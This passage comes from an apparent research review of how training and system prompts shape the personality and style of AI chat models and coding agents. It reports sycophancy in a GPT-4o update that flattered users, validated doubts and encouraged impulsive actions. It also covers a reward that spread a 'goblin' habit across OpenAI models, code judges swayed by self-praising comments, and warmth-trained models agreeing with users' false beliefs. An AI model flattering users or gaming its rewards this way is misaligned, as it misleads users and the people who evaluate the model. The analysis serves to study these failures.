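The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on their own, including new ways of using feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. In an early assessment, OpenAI said it believed that the changes together had weakened its primary reward signal, "which had been holding sycophancy in check", and that the ratings had probably added to the problem because users sometimes favour agreeable answers.

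The earlier formula shows that a small second reward signal might be enough to make a model flatter more often than not. Suppose the primary signal scores a flattering answer 0.1 below a plain one, and the model starts out equally likely to write either. With β = 0.1, it flatters 27% of the time after training. If a second signal scores the flattering answer 0.15 higher than the plain one, the flattering answer's total score is 0.05 higher, and the share rises to 62%. These numbers are hypothetical because OpenAI hasn't published the weights of its reward signals.

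The update did well in OpenAI's evaluations before release, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy in its release process and decided to go ahead. The user trial was a weak safeguard because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and a model trained to earn those ratings is likely to score well on them.

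Late on Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt to reduce the harm quickly. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about 24 hours. OpenAI said the behaviour was a safety concern as well as an annoyance, because besides flattering users, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions. In a shorter account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, the company said it had paid too much attention to short-term feedback.

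In the notation of the first section, the update changed the weights θ, the emergency fix changed the prompt s, and the rollback restored the old θ. OpenAI says the new prompt mitigated much of the problem but gives no measurements, so we don't know how large its effect was. The new prompt was also in use for only a day or so before OpenAI brought back the old model.

### Tests on coding work

Almost all of this evidence comes from chat, general questions and school mathematics, and the GPT-4o update changed a chat product. Research on coding has mostly examined the judges rather than how their preferences affect an agent.

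*Don't Judge Code by Its Cover* (2025) tested whether superficial changes to programs in five languages affected language models' judgments of whether the code was correct. Longer variable names, claims of authority and comments asserting that the code was right usually made the models judge it more favourably. Every model was susceptible, and larger ones weren't reliably better. If a developer used such a model to supply rewards in training, a coding agent might learn to write long names and comments that praise its own code. Other influences can outweigh this one, though. The Cursor team complained that GPT-5 used single-letter names.

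Coding agents can also learn from rewards that involve no judge. Wang and colleagues describe training in which a program checks the result, for example by running unit tests. The final message doesn't affect whether the tests pass, so they give the agent no reason to flatter anyone. But responses can still grow longer. The review *Beyond Passing Tests* reports that Liu and colleagues found a flaw in GRPO that lengthens responses, especially incorrect ones, even with this kind of reward. It describes this flaw and the length bias of reward models as plausible causes of verbose code, but notes that nobody has directly studied how either affects code quality.

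The same review describes SlopCodeBench, a test in which agents repeatedly extend their own programs. In most runs, the code became more verbose over time. Explicit instructions about quality made the first version less verbose, but the code then deteriorated just as fast as without them.

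## How personality is trained, and how it spreads beyond its prompt

Preference training can give a model habits that nobody wanted, but developers also train personality on purpose. They often write a prompt that describes a character, collect the answers a model gives with that prompt, and then train a model to answer the same way without it. The style is then in the weights, so it can appear in any product that uses the model.

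### Copying a prompt into the weights

The most direct method is context distillation. Askell, Bai and colleagues introduced it in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021) to replace a long prompt of fourteen sample conversations in which an assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt improved the model's behaviour, but it took up room in the context and used extra computing power with every answer, so they trained a copy of the model to behave without the prompt as the original did with it.

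*Learning to Compress Prompts with Gist Tokens* (2023) gives the objective for a model that already answers requests. In the notation of the first section, training minimises

L(θ′) = the average over requests x of D( p_θ(y | s, x) ‖ p_θ′(y | x) )

The original model θ receives the system prompt s, and the copy θ′ doesn't. D is again the Kullback–Leibler divergence, here averaged over the prompted original's answers. The loss is zero when the copy gives every answer the same probability as the prompted original does. Both start with the same weights, as *Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) points out, so the difference in their inputs and predictions drives the training.

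Suppose a playful system prompt makes a model open with a joke in 80% of its answers, and without the prompt it does so in 10%. If that is the only difference, the loss at the start is

0.8 × ln(0.8 / 0.1) + 0.2 × ln(0.2 / 0.9) = 1.36

The loss is 0.19 when the copy jokes 50% of the time, falls to zero at 80%, the rate the prompt produced, and rises to 0.14 at 95%. Context distillation therefore copies the prompt's joke rate and does not tend to exaggerate it. Preference training does tend to exaggerate, as in the earlier example where a 55% preference for long answers led the model to give them 88% of the time.

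Training the model on the text of the prompt would not achieve this. Askell and colleagues give the example of a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. A model with the list in its context predicts 64 next, whereas a model trained on the list only learns that such lists are common, so it doesn't predict 64 straight away. Similarly, training on the sentence "Be concise" would mostly make a model more likely to write "Be concise".

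The distilled model performed almost as well as the prompted one. In the larger models, distillation reduced toxic language about as much as the prompt did. Contractors who chatted with both versions preferred the prompted one about 53% of the time, which Askell and colleagues regard as weak evidence that distillation made the model slightly worse. In 2022, Choi and colleagues applied the method to short prompts, including some that define a persona, according to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024).

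A coding agent's maker could do the same with a line such as "be concise" and then delete the line. To an outsider, this would look the same as the deletions from the Claude Code and Codex prompts, which some readers attribute to training.

### Open Character Training

"Character training" is AI companies' term for deliberately shaping a model's personality, and they don't disclose their methods in full. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published the first open version in *Open Character Training*. They trained three small models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B) in three stages to take on each of eleven personas. These included a humorous persona, a sarcastic one, and a sycophantic one that agreed with everything and heaped praise on the user.

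First, the researchers wrote a "constitution" for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. The humorous one includes "I am not afraid to gently tease or use playful banter". The researchers revised the wording after testing early versions of the trained models.

The second stage was a form of distillation. A larger model, GLM 4.5 Air, acted as the teacher and answered a set of requests in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The student model answered the same requests without those instructions. The researchers then trained the student with direct preference optimization (DPO), which uses pairs of preferred and rejected answers and needs no separate reward model. The teacher's answer was always the preferred one and the student's the rejected one. The researchers left the teacher's system prompt out of the training data, so the student learned to answer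 in character without it.

This differs from context distillation because the teacher was another model. GLM wrote every preferred answer and the student wrote every rejected one, so the student could also have learned GLM's usual length or phrasing, regardless of the persona.

In the third stage, which the researchers call introspection, the student wrote about itself. It wrote 1,000 answers to each of ten requests, such as one for a long Wikipedia-style biography, and held 2,000 conversations with a copy of itself. The researchers then fine-tuned it on all 12,000 texts to fill in details that the constitution leaves out. In one biography, the nonchalant version of Llama wrote that its name is short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI".

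To measure the change in character, Maiya and colleagues told each model to adopt one of two traits, such as "pedantic" or "supportive", without revealing which it had chosen. A judge model then guessed the trait from the answer. From 25,000 such answers, they ranked about 150 traits by how readily the model adopted them. The average correlation between the three models' rankings rose from 0.44 before training to 0.87 after training on the constitution for a loving persona. Two coding agents with similar personalities may therefore run on different models.

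### Trained, prompted and steered personas

Maiya and colleagues compared their trained personas with a system prompt containing the constitution and with steering, the method used in the praise experiments described earlier.

Researchers collected answers to 500 requests, then repeated the requests with an added instruction to drop the persona. They used eight such instructions, including "DO NOT ROLE-PLAY. Respond naturally only." A classifier then tried to identify the persona from each answer. The prompted models often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Steering preserved the persona much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma, but did poorly in Qwen. The trained models stayed in character most reliably on average, and those trained through all three stages did better than those stopped after the second.

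The prompted models had two conflicting instructions and followed the later one. Developers often want this behavior, so the result isn't a failure. A trained model has no earlier instruction to set aside because, as the test shows, training has made the persona its default style. A developer can therefore switch off a prompted personality with one sentence that may have little effect on a trained one.

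In a second test, the original model wrote the first reply in a conversation, and the persona model wrote the next one after the user said "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which is 1 when it identifies every persona correctly, was between 0.66 and 0.84 for models trained only through the second stage and between 0.86 and 0.95 for fully trained models. If a user of a coding agent switches models during a session, a new model with a weakly trained style might similarly imitate the old model's messages in the conversation history.

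A judge model also compared the answers for coherence. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model's answer.

| Model | Trained against prompted | Trained against steered |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 89.2% | 78.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 93.4% | 94.4% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 56.5% | 82.1% |

Gemma's 56.5% has a standard error of 6.2 points, so the prompted version may have been just as coherent. Gemma seemed to the researchers to exaggerate less than the other two models when playing a part. The judge, GLM 4.5 Air, was also the students' teacher model, so it may rate answers that resemble its own more highly. Maiya and colleagues acknowledge that using models as judges could make the results circular.

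All three models have fewer than 10 billion parameters. The much larger models in commercial coding agents probably follow persona prompts better, so training may have less of an advantage over prompting for them.

### Whether prompts and training work through the same directions

In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which offer a way to compare the two routes inside a model. Lambert (2025), in the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describes a persona vector as a direction in the model's activations, like the one for praise, except that researchers can extract it automatically from a plain description of the trait. They can use the vector to strengthen or suppress the trait, or they can measure the trait without changing the model by checking how far its activations lie along the vector. A later study that Lambert describes built ten vectors,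 one for each end of the Big Five personality dimensions, and found that they could be combined to control several traits at once.

Some evidence suggests that prompts and training use overlapping directions. Maiya and colleagues made their steering vectors by comparing answers with and without a persona's system prompt, and adding a vector produced the persona without the prompt. They also report that Chen and colleagues could monitor and steer traits during fine-tuning with persona vectors. Lambert suggests using the vectors to undo accidental personality changes from fine-tuning. Neither use would work well if fine-tuning changed personality in an entirely different way.

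Still, steering and training can't be identical, because steered answers were sometimes so exaggerated that they stopped making sense, while the trained models expressed the same personas more coherently. A single direction seems to capture the gist of a personality but miss much of the detail.

### The side effects of warmth

Prompts and training should have the same side effects if they worked in the same way. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2026) tested this for warmth in *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy*. They had GPT-4o rewrite 3,667 chatbot replies in a warmer tone without changing the facts, then fine-tuned Llama-8b, Llama-70b, Mistral-Small, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o itself on the rewritten replies.

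On questions with checkable answers, the warm models' error rate was 7.43 percentage points higher on average than the original models', and 8.6 points higher on medical questions. The gap grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief. Yet the training replies should have been as accurate as the original replies, since GPT-4o was told to change only the tone.

Fine-tuning alone doesn't explain the mistakes. When the researchers trained three of the models on "cold" (direct and emotionally neutral) versions of the same replies, the change in error rates ranged from a 3-point rise to a 13-point fall.

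They then gave the original versions of Llama-70b, Qwen-32b and GPT-4o a system prompt with the same instructions for warmth. Accuracy sometimes fell here too, but by less than after training and not as consistently across models and tasks. The largest drops, 14 points for Qwen-32b and 12 for Llama-70b, came when users stated false beliefs. So a prompt and training can have the same kind of side effect to different degrees. Some of the difference may be because the prompted replies were less warm, and a fair comparison would need both sets of replies to be equally warm.

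An earlier version of the study, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025), *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, includes the system prompt. The prompt describes the assistant as the user's "closest and most supportive friend", which goes far beyond the encouraging teammate in Codex's friendly personality. The tests also didn't include programming tasks. The results don't show how often a friendly coding agent would accept a user's mistaken diagnosis of a bug, but they are a good reason to test for this.

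As with praise, training for warmth may increase agreement. Ibrahim and colleagues suspect that warmth and a reluctance to contradict people occur together in human writing, and that a model trained on one therefore also learns the other.

Warmth didn't make the replies longer, perhaps because GPT-4o had been told to add very little when rewriting. The warm models' replies averaged 734 characters and the originals' 877.

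Maiya and colleagues saw almost no loss of ability in their trained models, except with a persona designed to mislead people, but their results on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, were mixed. With the loving persona, Qwen's score fell from 54.7% to 47.4%, while Gemma's rose from 43.9% to 46.6%. Qwen's score fell just as far with a candid persona meant to tell people hard truths, so warmth can't fully explain the drop.

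### How goblins spread through OpenAI's models

OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (29 April 2026) describes a mannerism that nobody chose to train into the company's models, unlike the personalities researchers chose to train in these experiments. The mannerism spread well beyond the personality it came from.

After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, users complained that the model was overfamiliar. OpenAI investigated its verbal tics, and a safety researcher who had come across a few "goblins" and "gremlins" asked the team to check those words too. The use of "goblin" in ChatGPT had risen by 175% since the launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. A rare word can rise that much and still be rare, and OpenAI says the increase didn't look especially alarming at the time.

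With GPT-5.4 the creatures became much more common, and OpenAI found that they clustered in one place. ChatGPT users could choose a personality called Nerdy, whose system prompt described "an unapologetically nerdy, playful and wise AI mentor" and called for "playful use of language". Nerdy accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses and 66.7% of its mentions of "goblin". Per response, that makes the word about 78 times as common under Nerdy as elsewhere:

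(66.7 / 2.5) / (33.3 / 97.5) ≈ 78

This figure alone doesn't show that the personality caused the goblins, because people who choose a nerdy assistant may also ask more questions about fantasy games.

OpenAI then examined the training, using Codex to compare outputs that contained "goblin" or "gremlin" with other outputs for the same task, so that differences in what users asked for would not affect the comparison. The reward designed to encourage the Nerdy personality stood out because it gave higher scores to the outputs with creature words in 76.2% of the datasets. It was meant to reward playful language in general, and creature metaphors were presumably an easy way for the model to sound playful. As the earlier calculations showed, training can turn even a slight advantage in score into a strong habit.

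### Why the samples without the prompt matter

The reward explains the goblin mentions in Nerdy responses, but a third of the mentions came from other responses. OpenAI had applied the reward only to samples with the Nerdy prompt. To see whether the habit was spreading, it tracked how often creature words appeared during training in samples with and without the prompt. Both rates rose by nearly the same proportion.

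Suppose early in training "goblin" appears in 100 of every 10,000 samples with the Nerdy prompt and in 2 of every 10,000 without it. If training only taught the model to follow the prompt more closely, the rate with the prompt might double to 200 while the rate without it stayed at 2. If both rates double, to 200 and 4, the model has become more likely to mention goblins with or without the prompt. The prompt can't have caused the increase in samples that don't include it, so the cause must be a change in the model's weights.

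The equal proportions also fit a simple mechanism. A model scores each possible next token, and the token's probability is proportional to e raised to that score. If training raises a rare word's score by δ in every context, its probability grows by a factor of about e^δ in each one. With δ = 0.69, the word becomes about twice as common both with the prompt and without it. OpenAI doesn't offer this explanation, and real training is more complicated, but the mechanism shows how a reward given in one setting can change behaviour in another.

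The comparison doesn't show what changed the weights, because another part of the training could have encouraged creature words in both kinds of sample. The audit makes the Nerdy reward the most likely cause, though OpenAI says only that the evidence "suggests" transfer. Training the same model with and without the reward would be a firmer test, but OpenAI's account doesn't mention such a test.

The habit could also spread to later models, because developers often reuse a model's outputs as training examples. If the rewarded outputs contain a verbal tic, the next round of training teaches it again, even without the Nerdy prompt or its reward. OpenAI found many examples with goblins and gremlins in the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5. It also found other suspect creatures, including raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons. OpenAI doesn't say how many of these examples came from Nerdy training.

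OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in mid-March 2026, and goblins became less common in GPT-5.4's responses. OpenAI also removed the reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 had started training before OpenAI found the cause. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy personality in ChatGPT, yet it mentioned goblins and gremlins more often than GPT-5.4 did without Nerdy.

### Goblins in Codex

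OpenAI's employees noticed the goblins as soon as they began testing GPT-5.5 in Codex, so the company added a rule to the agent's instructions. Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models, quoted it: "Never talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons, or other animals or creatures". The rule allows creatures that are clearly relevant to the user's request. The prompt contains the rule twice (Gizmodo, *‘Never Talk About Goblins’*).

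The same prompt may have encouraged the habit. It describes Codex as "intelligent, playful, curious, and deeply present", with "a vivid inner life". A Codex prompt for GPT-5.4 had used the pragmatic description quoted earlier, so the model and the prompt's personality both changed between the two versions. If GPT-5.5 had learned to treat creature metaphors as a form of playfulness, describing the agent as playful could lead it to use them. OpenAI doesn't mention this passage in its explanation, although it jokes that Codex is "quite nerdy", and it doesn't say what prompt its employees were using when they first noticed the goblins.

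Barron Roth, a Google employee, searched the logs of his chats with agents that ran GPT-5.5 in OpenClaw, a different harness from Codex, and found that at least one had used "goblin" several times in one day. Gizmodo reported that Nick Pash, who works on Codex at OpenAI, replied that this was "indeed one of the reasons" for the rule. Codex's prompt can't have affected agents in OpenClaw, which suggests that the habit comes from the model's weights, unless Roth's own instructions called for a whimsical tone.

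*goblin mode 24 hours later*, a LessWrong post, is more sceptical. It describes about an hour of failed attempts to get OpenAI's models to mention goblins in single-reply chats, either with no system prompt or with the one from Codex. The Codex prompt forbids mentioning goblins, so the result with it is unsurprising, and the result without a system prompt doesn't rule out a rare habit. If a model used the word once in every 1,000 replies, 100 replies would contain no goblins about 90% of the time. A coding agent also writes many messages in a session, so a rare word has far more chances to appear than in a single reply.

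A developer who builds her own agent on GPT-5.5 uses the same model without the ban, so she may see a habit that Codex users rarely see. She might also encourage it by accident if she uses the sample personality in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 prompting guide*, which has "a vivid conversational presence" and is much like the personality in Codex.

OpenAI has published a command that starts Codex without the goblin rule. It deletes every instruction line containing the word "goblins" and keeps the rest, including the description of a playful agent. Any goblins that still appear could come from the weights alone or from the weights and that description together. To tell which, a user would have to delete the description as well and compare the results.

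## What changes when only the system prompt changes

Several researchers and companies have run the same model on coding tasks and changed only the system prompt. They found that the prompt can greatly change the form of an agent's work, but most measured code, workflow or correctness, so there is much less evidence about the text an agent writes to its user.

### Code length under four system prompts

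Bohr (2025), in *Show and Tell*, had Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro write the same Python program 160 times. The program had to scan a directory for CSV files (tables stored as plain text), check that they contained four required columns, calculate a few statistics and save them. The request was always the same, but Bohr used four system prompts, with 40 samples for each:

- an empty prompt
- two very short Python functions as examples of good code
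- instructions, such as "No defensive coding unless explicitly required" and "Write the minimum code that works"
- the instructions and the examples together

| System prompt | Mean length in tokens | Functions and classes with documentation | Functions per file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 99.6% | 3.2 |
| Examples | 2,036 | 99.5% | 4.4 |
| Instructions | 1,113 | 37.9% | 2.0 |
| Both | 759 | 28.0% | 2.2 |

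The instructions alone shortened the code by 56%, and the combination by 70%. These differences are too large to be explained by chance, since the gap between the empty prompt and the instructions is nearly eight times the typical spread within each group.

Much of the saving came from writing less documentation. The instructions told the model to leave it out unless a function's purpose was unclear. The examples had no documentation either, but with only the examples, the model still documented almost everything. It did split its code into more functions, perhaps because the examples were small functions. It seems to have copied only some features of the examples, and the explicit rule was much better at reducing documentation.

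The examples were also unusually close to the task. One read a CSV file, and the other calculated total events, unique users and the average value for each type of event, which were the statistics the program had to produce. Some of the shortening may therefore have come from reusing a compact solution. Examples from an unrelated program might have less effect.

Counting the revised versions described below, 317 of the 320 programs passed Bohr's test, which was deliberately easy. It ran each program on one valid five-row file, and a program could pass by printing the statistics, even though the task was to save them.

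A program that had lost useful error checks would still pass. Bohr counted such checks per line of code and found more of them with the instructions, which he attributes to essential checks remaining while the rest of the program shrank. However, a higher rate in a much shorter program can still mean fewer checks. The rate was 0.0728 with both instructions and examples and 0.0491 with the empty prompt. If the number of lines fell in proportion to the number of tokens, the ratio of total checks was

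(0.0728 × 759) / (0.0491 × 2,560) = 0.44

The shortest programs would then have had fewer than half as many checks as the longest. The real drop may be smaller, because removing documentation saves many tokens without necessarily removing lines of code.

Bohr extracted only the code from each reply, so the experiment doesn't show whether the prompts also shortened the explanations around it. The experiment covers one model and one task, and the model didn't have the tools of a coding agent.

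### Why a request to revise made the code longer

After the model wrote each program, Bohr showed it the code and asked it to "Review and improve this code for readability, maintainability, and error handling." The code became longer with all four prompts.

| System prompt | First version | Revised version | Tokens added | Growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty | 2,560 | 2,826 | 266 | 10% |
| Examples | 2,036 | 2,304 | 268 | 13% |
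| Instructions | 1,113 | 1,288 | 175 | 16% |
| Both | 759 | 885 | 126 | 17% |

The simplest explanation is that the request asked for things that make programs longer. Handling errors requires extra code, and the model apparently tried to make the programs more maintainable by splitting them into more functions, adding between one and two per file on average.

Adding error handling didn't violate the instructions either, because they ruled out defensive code "unless explicitly required" and the user had now asked for it. The rate of error checks rose most in the programs written under the instructions, which had probably been missing the most checks.

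The model added fewer tokens to a program when it had instructions, and Bohr concludes that instructions keep limiting the code as it grows. But those programs grew the most in percentage terms. They started shorter, so the model had less code to expand, and the smaller additions don't necessarily show that the instructions were still limiting the code.

Whichever measure is used, most of the original difference remained after the revision. Before the revision, programs written with instructions and examples were 30% as long as those written with the empty prompt. Afterwards, they were 31% as long. Similarly, instructions improved the first version in SlopCodeBench but did not slow the later decline.

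The revised code may have stayed short because of the system prompt or because the model was editing a short program. Bohr could have tested this by giving the model the same short programs with an empty system prompt and asking for the same revision. Bohr could also have tried a request that doesn't call for more code, such as "make this simpler". Without that comparison, we can't tell whether revising makes code longer in general or whether this particular request did.

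### Claude with Codex's system prompt

Breunig and nilenso ran Claude Opus 4.5 as a complete coding agent on tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, a benchmark of realistic software problems, once with Claude Code's system prompt and once with Codex's.

With Claude Code's prompt, the agent worked by trial and error, making a change, looking at what broke and fixing it. With Codex's prompt, it read the documentation and code first, then implemented the solution in one go. The difference appeared early in each task and recurred across many problems.

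The article is inconsistent about the harness. It introduces the experiment by explaining that OpenCode lets users supply their own system prompts, but says that both agents ran in the Claude Code harness. nilenso's companion article, *Codex CLI vs Claude Code on autonomy* (2026), also mentions using Claude Code with Codex's prompt, so Claude Code seems more likely, though not certain.

The harness matters because a system prompt can refer to tools. The starter prompt in OpenAI's Codex guide, for example, includes instructions to edit files with `apply_patch` and keep a plan in `update_plan`. In a harness without those tools, the model would need substitutes, which could change its workflow even if the prompt's advice about how to work had no effect.

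Some of that advice could also explain the result directly. The same starter prompt includes instructions to decide which files are needed before the first tool call and to read them together. A model that followed these instructions would read files before editing them, though Breunig may have used a different version of the prompt.

The prompts also differ in how independently they tell the agent to work. Claude Code's prompt encourages the model to ask the user questions and provides a tool for doing so. A Codex prompt tells the model to keep going until it has solved the problem. Benchmark tasks usually have no user to answer questions, so the experiment may have missed a difference that people would notice in daily use.

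The prompts also differ on the final message. nilenso quotes an older Claude Code prompt with an instruction to "just stop" after working on a file, without explaining what was done. The Codex prompt includes an instruction to explain the outcome clearly. Opus 4.5 would probably write longer final messages with the Codex prompt, but Breunig doesn't report their length, or anything about praise or tone.

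Breunig argues that the model sets a ceiling on performance and the system prompt determines whether the agent reaches it. This experiment supports a narrower claim, that the same model can work in noticeably different ways under different system prompts. It doesn't support the claim about performance, because the agent solved every task in the subset with either prompt.

Swapping the system prompt might have less effect on a model trained to work in one particular way. The prompt for GPT-5.2-Codex is half as long as the one for GPT-5.2 and lacks its sections on autonomy and ambition. nilenso infers that OpenAI trained the Codex model to work independently. If so, giving it Claude Code's prompt might not make it ask many more questions.

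### When extra instructions change the result

A prompt's effect can also depend on what else the model receives. In *An Empirical Study on the Effects of System Prompts in Instruction-Tuned Models*, Cheng and Mastropaolo (2026) tested four small and medium-sized open models on 230 Java and 230 Python problems. They started with a 21-token system prompt that told the model to generate a method from a description, then added one rule at a time until the prompt reached 117 tokens. The rules were to follow the required function signature (its name, inputs and output type), handle invalid inputs, think through the problem privately, and cover edge cases.

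The study also varied the user's message, which had no examples, three fixed examples, or three examples chosen for their similarity to the task. Combined with different ways of sampling and scoring the answers, this made 360 configurations. The table shows the share of problems that GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, solved when it always chose the most probable next token.

| Language and examples | Shortest prompt | Longest prompt |
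|---|---|---|
| Java, no examples | 39.6% | 40.0% |
| Java, fixed examples | 14.4% | 29.6% |
| Java, similar examples | 26.1% | 39.6% |
| Python, no examples | 20.9% | 17.0% |
| Python, fixed examples | 22.2% | 22.2% |
| Python, similar examples | 20.9% | 20.0% |

Only the improvements in Java with examples were statistically significant. The examples had made the Java results much worse, and the extra rules recovered some or all of the loss. The model may have copied features of the examples that didn't suit the task, and the rules may have refocused it on the requirements, but Cheng and Mastropaolo's results don't establish the cause.

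Without examples, the extra rules made no reliable difference in either language. With the best Java prompt, the model solved only six more problems than with the shortest one. Someone who tested the rules only in Python might conclude they were useless, while someone who tested only in Java with examples might conclude every prompt needed them.

The study measured correctness, not style. The rule about invalid inputs probably made the code longer, but Cheng and Mastropaolo didn't report its length. Still, the effect of a style instruction might depend on context in the same way.

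Advice about examples has changed as models have improved. After a conversation with the Claude Code team, Willison noted that adding examples to a system prompt is no longer best practice for models such as Claude Fable 5 or Opus 4.8. This is consistent with Bohr's finding that examples shorten code when combined with instructions, since a model might follow a plain instruction well enough without examples, or might copy the examples too closely.

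A single sentence in the prompt can have a large effect on a newer model. Anthropic's documentation for Claude Fable 5.2, quoted by Willison (2026), suggests telling the model that it is "the owner and long-term maintainer of this codebase" and can decide on its design. In Anthropic's own tests on small coding tasks, the model merged duplicated code into a shared function in under 10% of runs without this sentence and in about 75% with it. The sentence doesn't mention duplication, so a reader of the prompt would have had trouble predicting this result. The change concerns the structure of the code more than the agent's manner.

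### Anthropic's limits of 25 and 100 words

Limits on an agent's text can also affect the quality of its work. In April 2026, Anthropic added a line to Claude Code's system prompt that limited text between tool calls to 25 words and final messages to 100 words. Only the limit on final messages had an exception, for tasks that needed more detail.

Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* says that Claude Opus 4.7 tended to be more verbose than its predecessor. Anthropic wanted to reduce this through training, prompting and changes to how the product displayed the model's thinking. It tested the new system prompt line internally for several weeks, found no decline in the evaluations it ran, and released the line to customers with Opus 4.7 on 16 April.

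While investigating complaints about Claude Code's quality, Anthropic ran more ablations, in which it removed individual lines from the prompt and measured the effect, using a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic reversed the change on 20 April, four days after releasing it.

The ablation is good evidence about the line because the model and the rest of the prompt stayed the same. The drop also appeared in two models, which makes an accident less likely. But Anthropic doesn't say how many tasks the evaluation contained or how much its scores normally vary. Suppose it had 500 tasks and the agent solved about 80% of them. The standard error of the difference between two independent runs would be

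√(2 × 0.8 × 0.2 / 500) = 0.025

or 2.5 percentage points, so a 3-point drop in one comparison could easily be chance. With several thousand tasks or repeated runs, it would be much more convincing. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the 3% means percentage points or a proportion of the original score.

Anthropic said the line hurt coding quality "in combination with other prompt changes", so it's also unclear whether the line would do harm without those changes. Suppose the score was 80 with the old prompt and 77 with the line and the other changes, and removing the line brings it back to 80. Perhaps the line always lowers the score by 3 points, or perhaps it does so only alongside the other changes. To tell which, Anthropic would have to test the old prompt with the line added, in addition to ablating the line from the new prompt.

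The distinction matters to a developer who wants to use the same limits in her own agent. If the line is harmful by itself, she should expect similar harm. If it was harmful only in combination with other text in Claude Code's prompt, her agent might be unaffected. Elsewhere in its account, Anthropic says that the line had an "outsized effect on intelligence", which suggests the line was mostly responsible, but it doesn't publish the comparison needed to confirm this.

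It is also unclear which of the two limits caused the damage, though the limit on narration seems more likely. Text that an agent writes between tool calls stays in its context, where it can help the model keep track of its findings and plans. A limit of 25 words leaves little room for this. Anthropic's statement that Opus 4.7's verbosity makes it "smarter on hard problems" fits this explanation, but the company doesn't report testing the limits separately.

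It also doesn't report how much shorter the agent's messages became, so we learn more from the incident about the possible downsides of a style instruction than about how well it worked.

Users' complaints from that spring are poor evidence about the line's effect, because two other faults affected Claude Code in the preceding weeks. Anthropic lowered the default effort from high to medium on 4 March and raised it again on 7 April. From 26 March to 10 April, a bug repeatedly deleted the model's earlier thinking from sessions that had been idle for more than an hour, which made the agent forgetful and repetitive.

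The bug caused that repetition by changing the context, which no longer included a record of why the agent had taken its earlier steps. Neither the system prompt nor the model's weights caused it, but a user could easily have mistaken it for a habit of the model or the effect of a new instruction.

Anthropic wrote the length limits for Opus 4.7, but they also reached users of Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. Anthropic says it will restrict such changes to the models they are meant for, test every system prompt change on each model, and continue to run ablations on individual lines.

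### Asking Codex for status updates

Instructions about style sometimes interfere with the task. Asking older Codex models for status updates, which OpenAI advised against, could make the agent stop before it had finished.

A likely reason is that an agent has to distinguish progress updates from final messages. In many harnesses, the agent continues as long as the model makes tool calls and stops when the model replies with text alone. If the model writes "I've found the bug and will fix it next" without also calling a tool, the harness may end the turn before the model fixes the bug.

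With GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI introduced a label called `phase`, which it says is meant to keep the model from stopping early when a prompt asks for preambles. The label marks each message as either commentary or the final answer, and the harness must return the labels to the model with the conversation history. OpenAI warns that performance can fall significantly if the harness drops them.

The advice about prompting for updates also changed with GPT-5.3-Codex. In earlier models, the updates were "system-generated rather than promptable", so asking for more of them risked making the agent stop early and gave the developer no control over their style. From GPT-5.3-Codex on, developers can use the prompt to adjust the frequency, length and tone of the updates, so asking for regular updates can now be useful.

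Developers can easily apply the wrong advice, because the migration checklist near the top of OpenAI's guide still tells them to remove all such requests, and the exception for GPT-5.3-Codex appears only later in the document. A developer who followed only the checklist would needlessly give up control over the updates.

OpenAI bases all of this on its own experience with the models. Its guide doesn't report how often older agents stopped early, with or without requests for updates, so the size of the problem is unknown.

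### "Good catch" and "You're absolutely right"

Stock phrases should be a simple test of what a system prompt can change, since they are easy to count. OpenAI's guide lists "Good catch", "Aha" and "Got it" among the repetitive phrases OpenAI has been tracking in Codex. The guide recommends asking the model, at the end of a disappointing turn, how its instructions could be improved. It suggests doing this several times, looking for suggestions that recur, and testing whether the resulting change helps.

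The testing is essential because a model's explanation of its own behaviour may be wrong. The explanation might attribute a phrase to an instruction to be friendly when the model would have used the phrase without that instruction. OpenAI says this method can typically correct such problems, but doesn't report how often the phrases appeared before and after a correction.

The best-known phrase of this kind is Claude's "You're absolutely right". Claude Code used to have a rule against excessive praise that gave this phrase as its example. nilenso reported that Claude still effusively validated users despite the rule. The rule disappeared with the release of Opus 4.6 in February 2026.

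Continued use of the phrase doesn't prove that the rule had no effect. Suppose Claude Code opened 4% of its messages with the phrase before the rule and 1% afterwards. Someone who read 200 messages a week would still see it about twice, and might reasonably complain that the rule didn't work, even though it had cut the phrase's use by three-quarters.

Removing the rule later doesn't show whether it worked either, because the model changed at the same time. If the phrase became rarer with Opus 4.6, training could be responsible. If it became more common, the cause could be the missing rule or the new model's own tendency to use the phrase. A proper test would run Opus 4.5 on the same conversations with and without the rule and count how often the phrase appears. Some of those conversations should include the user correcting the agent, since that is when the agent has most reason to say that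 the user is right.

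## What changes when only the model changes

When several models receive the same prompt, their output differs enough for a simple program to identify which model wrote it almost every time. This is strong evidence that the model affects the output, but two models can be easy to tell apart without differing much in length, praise or anything else a user would notice.

### Telling five chat models apart

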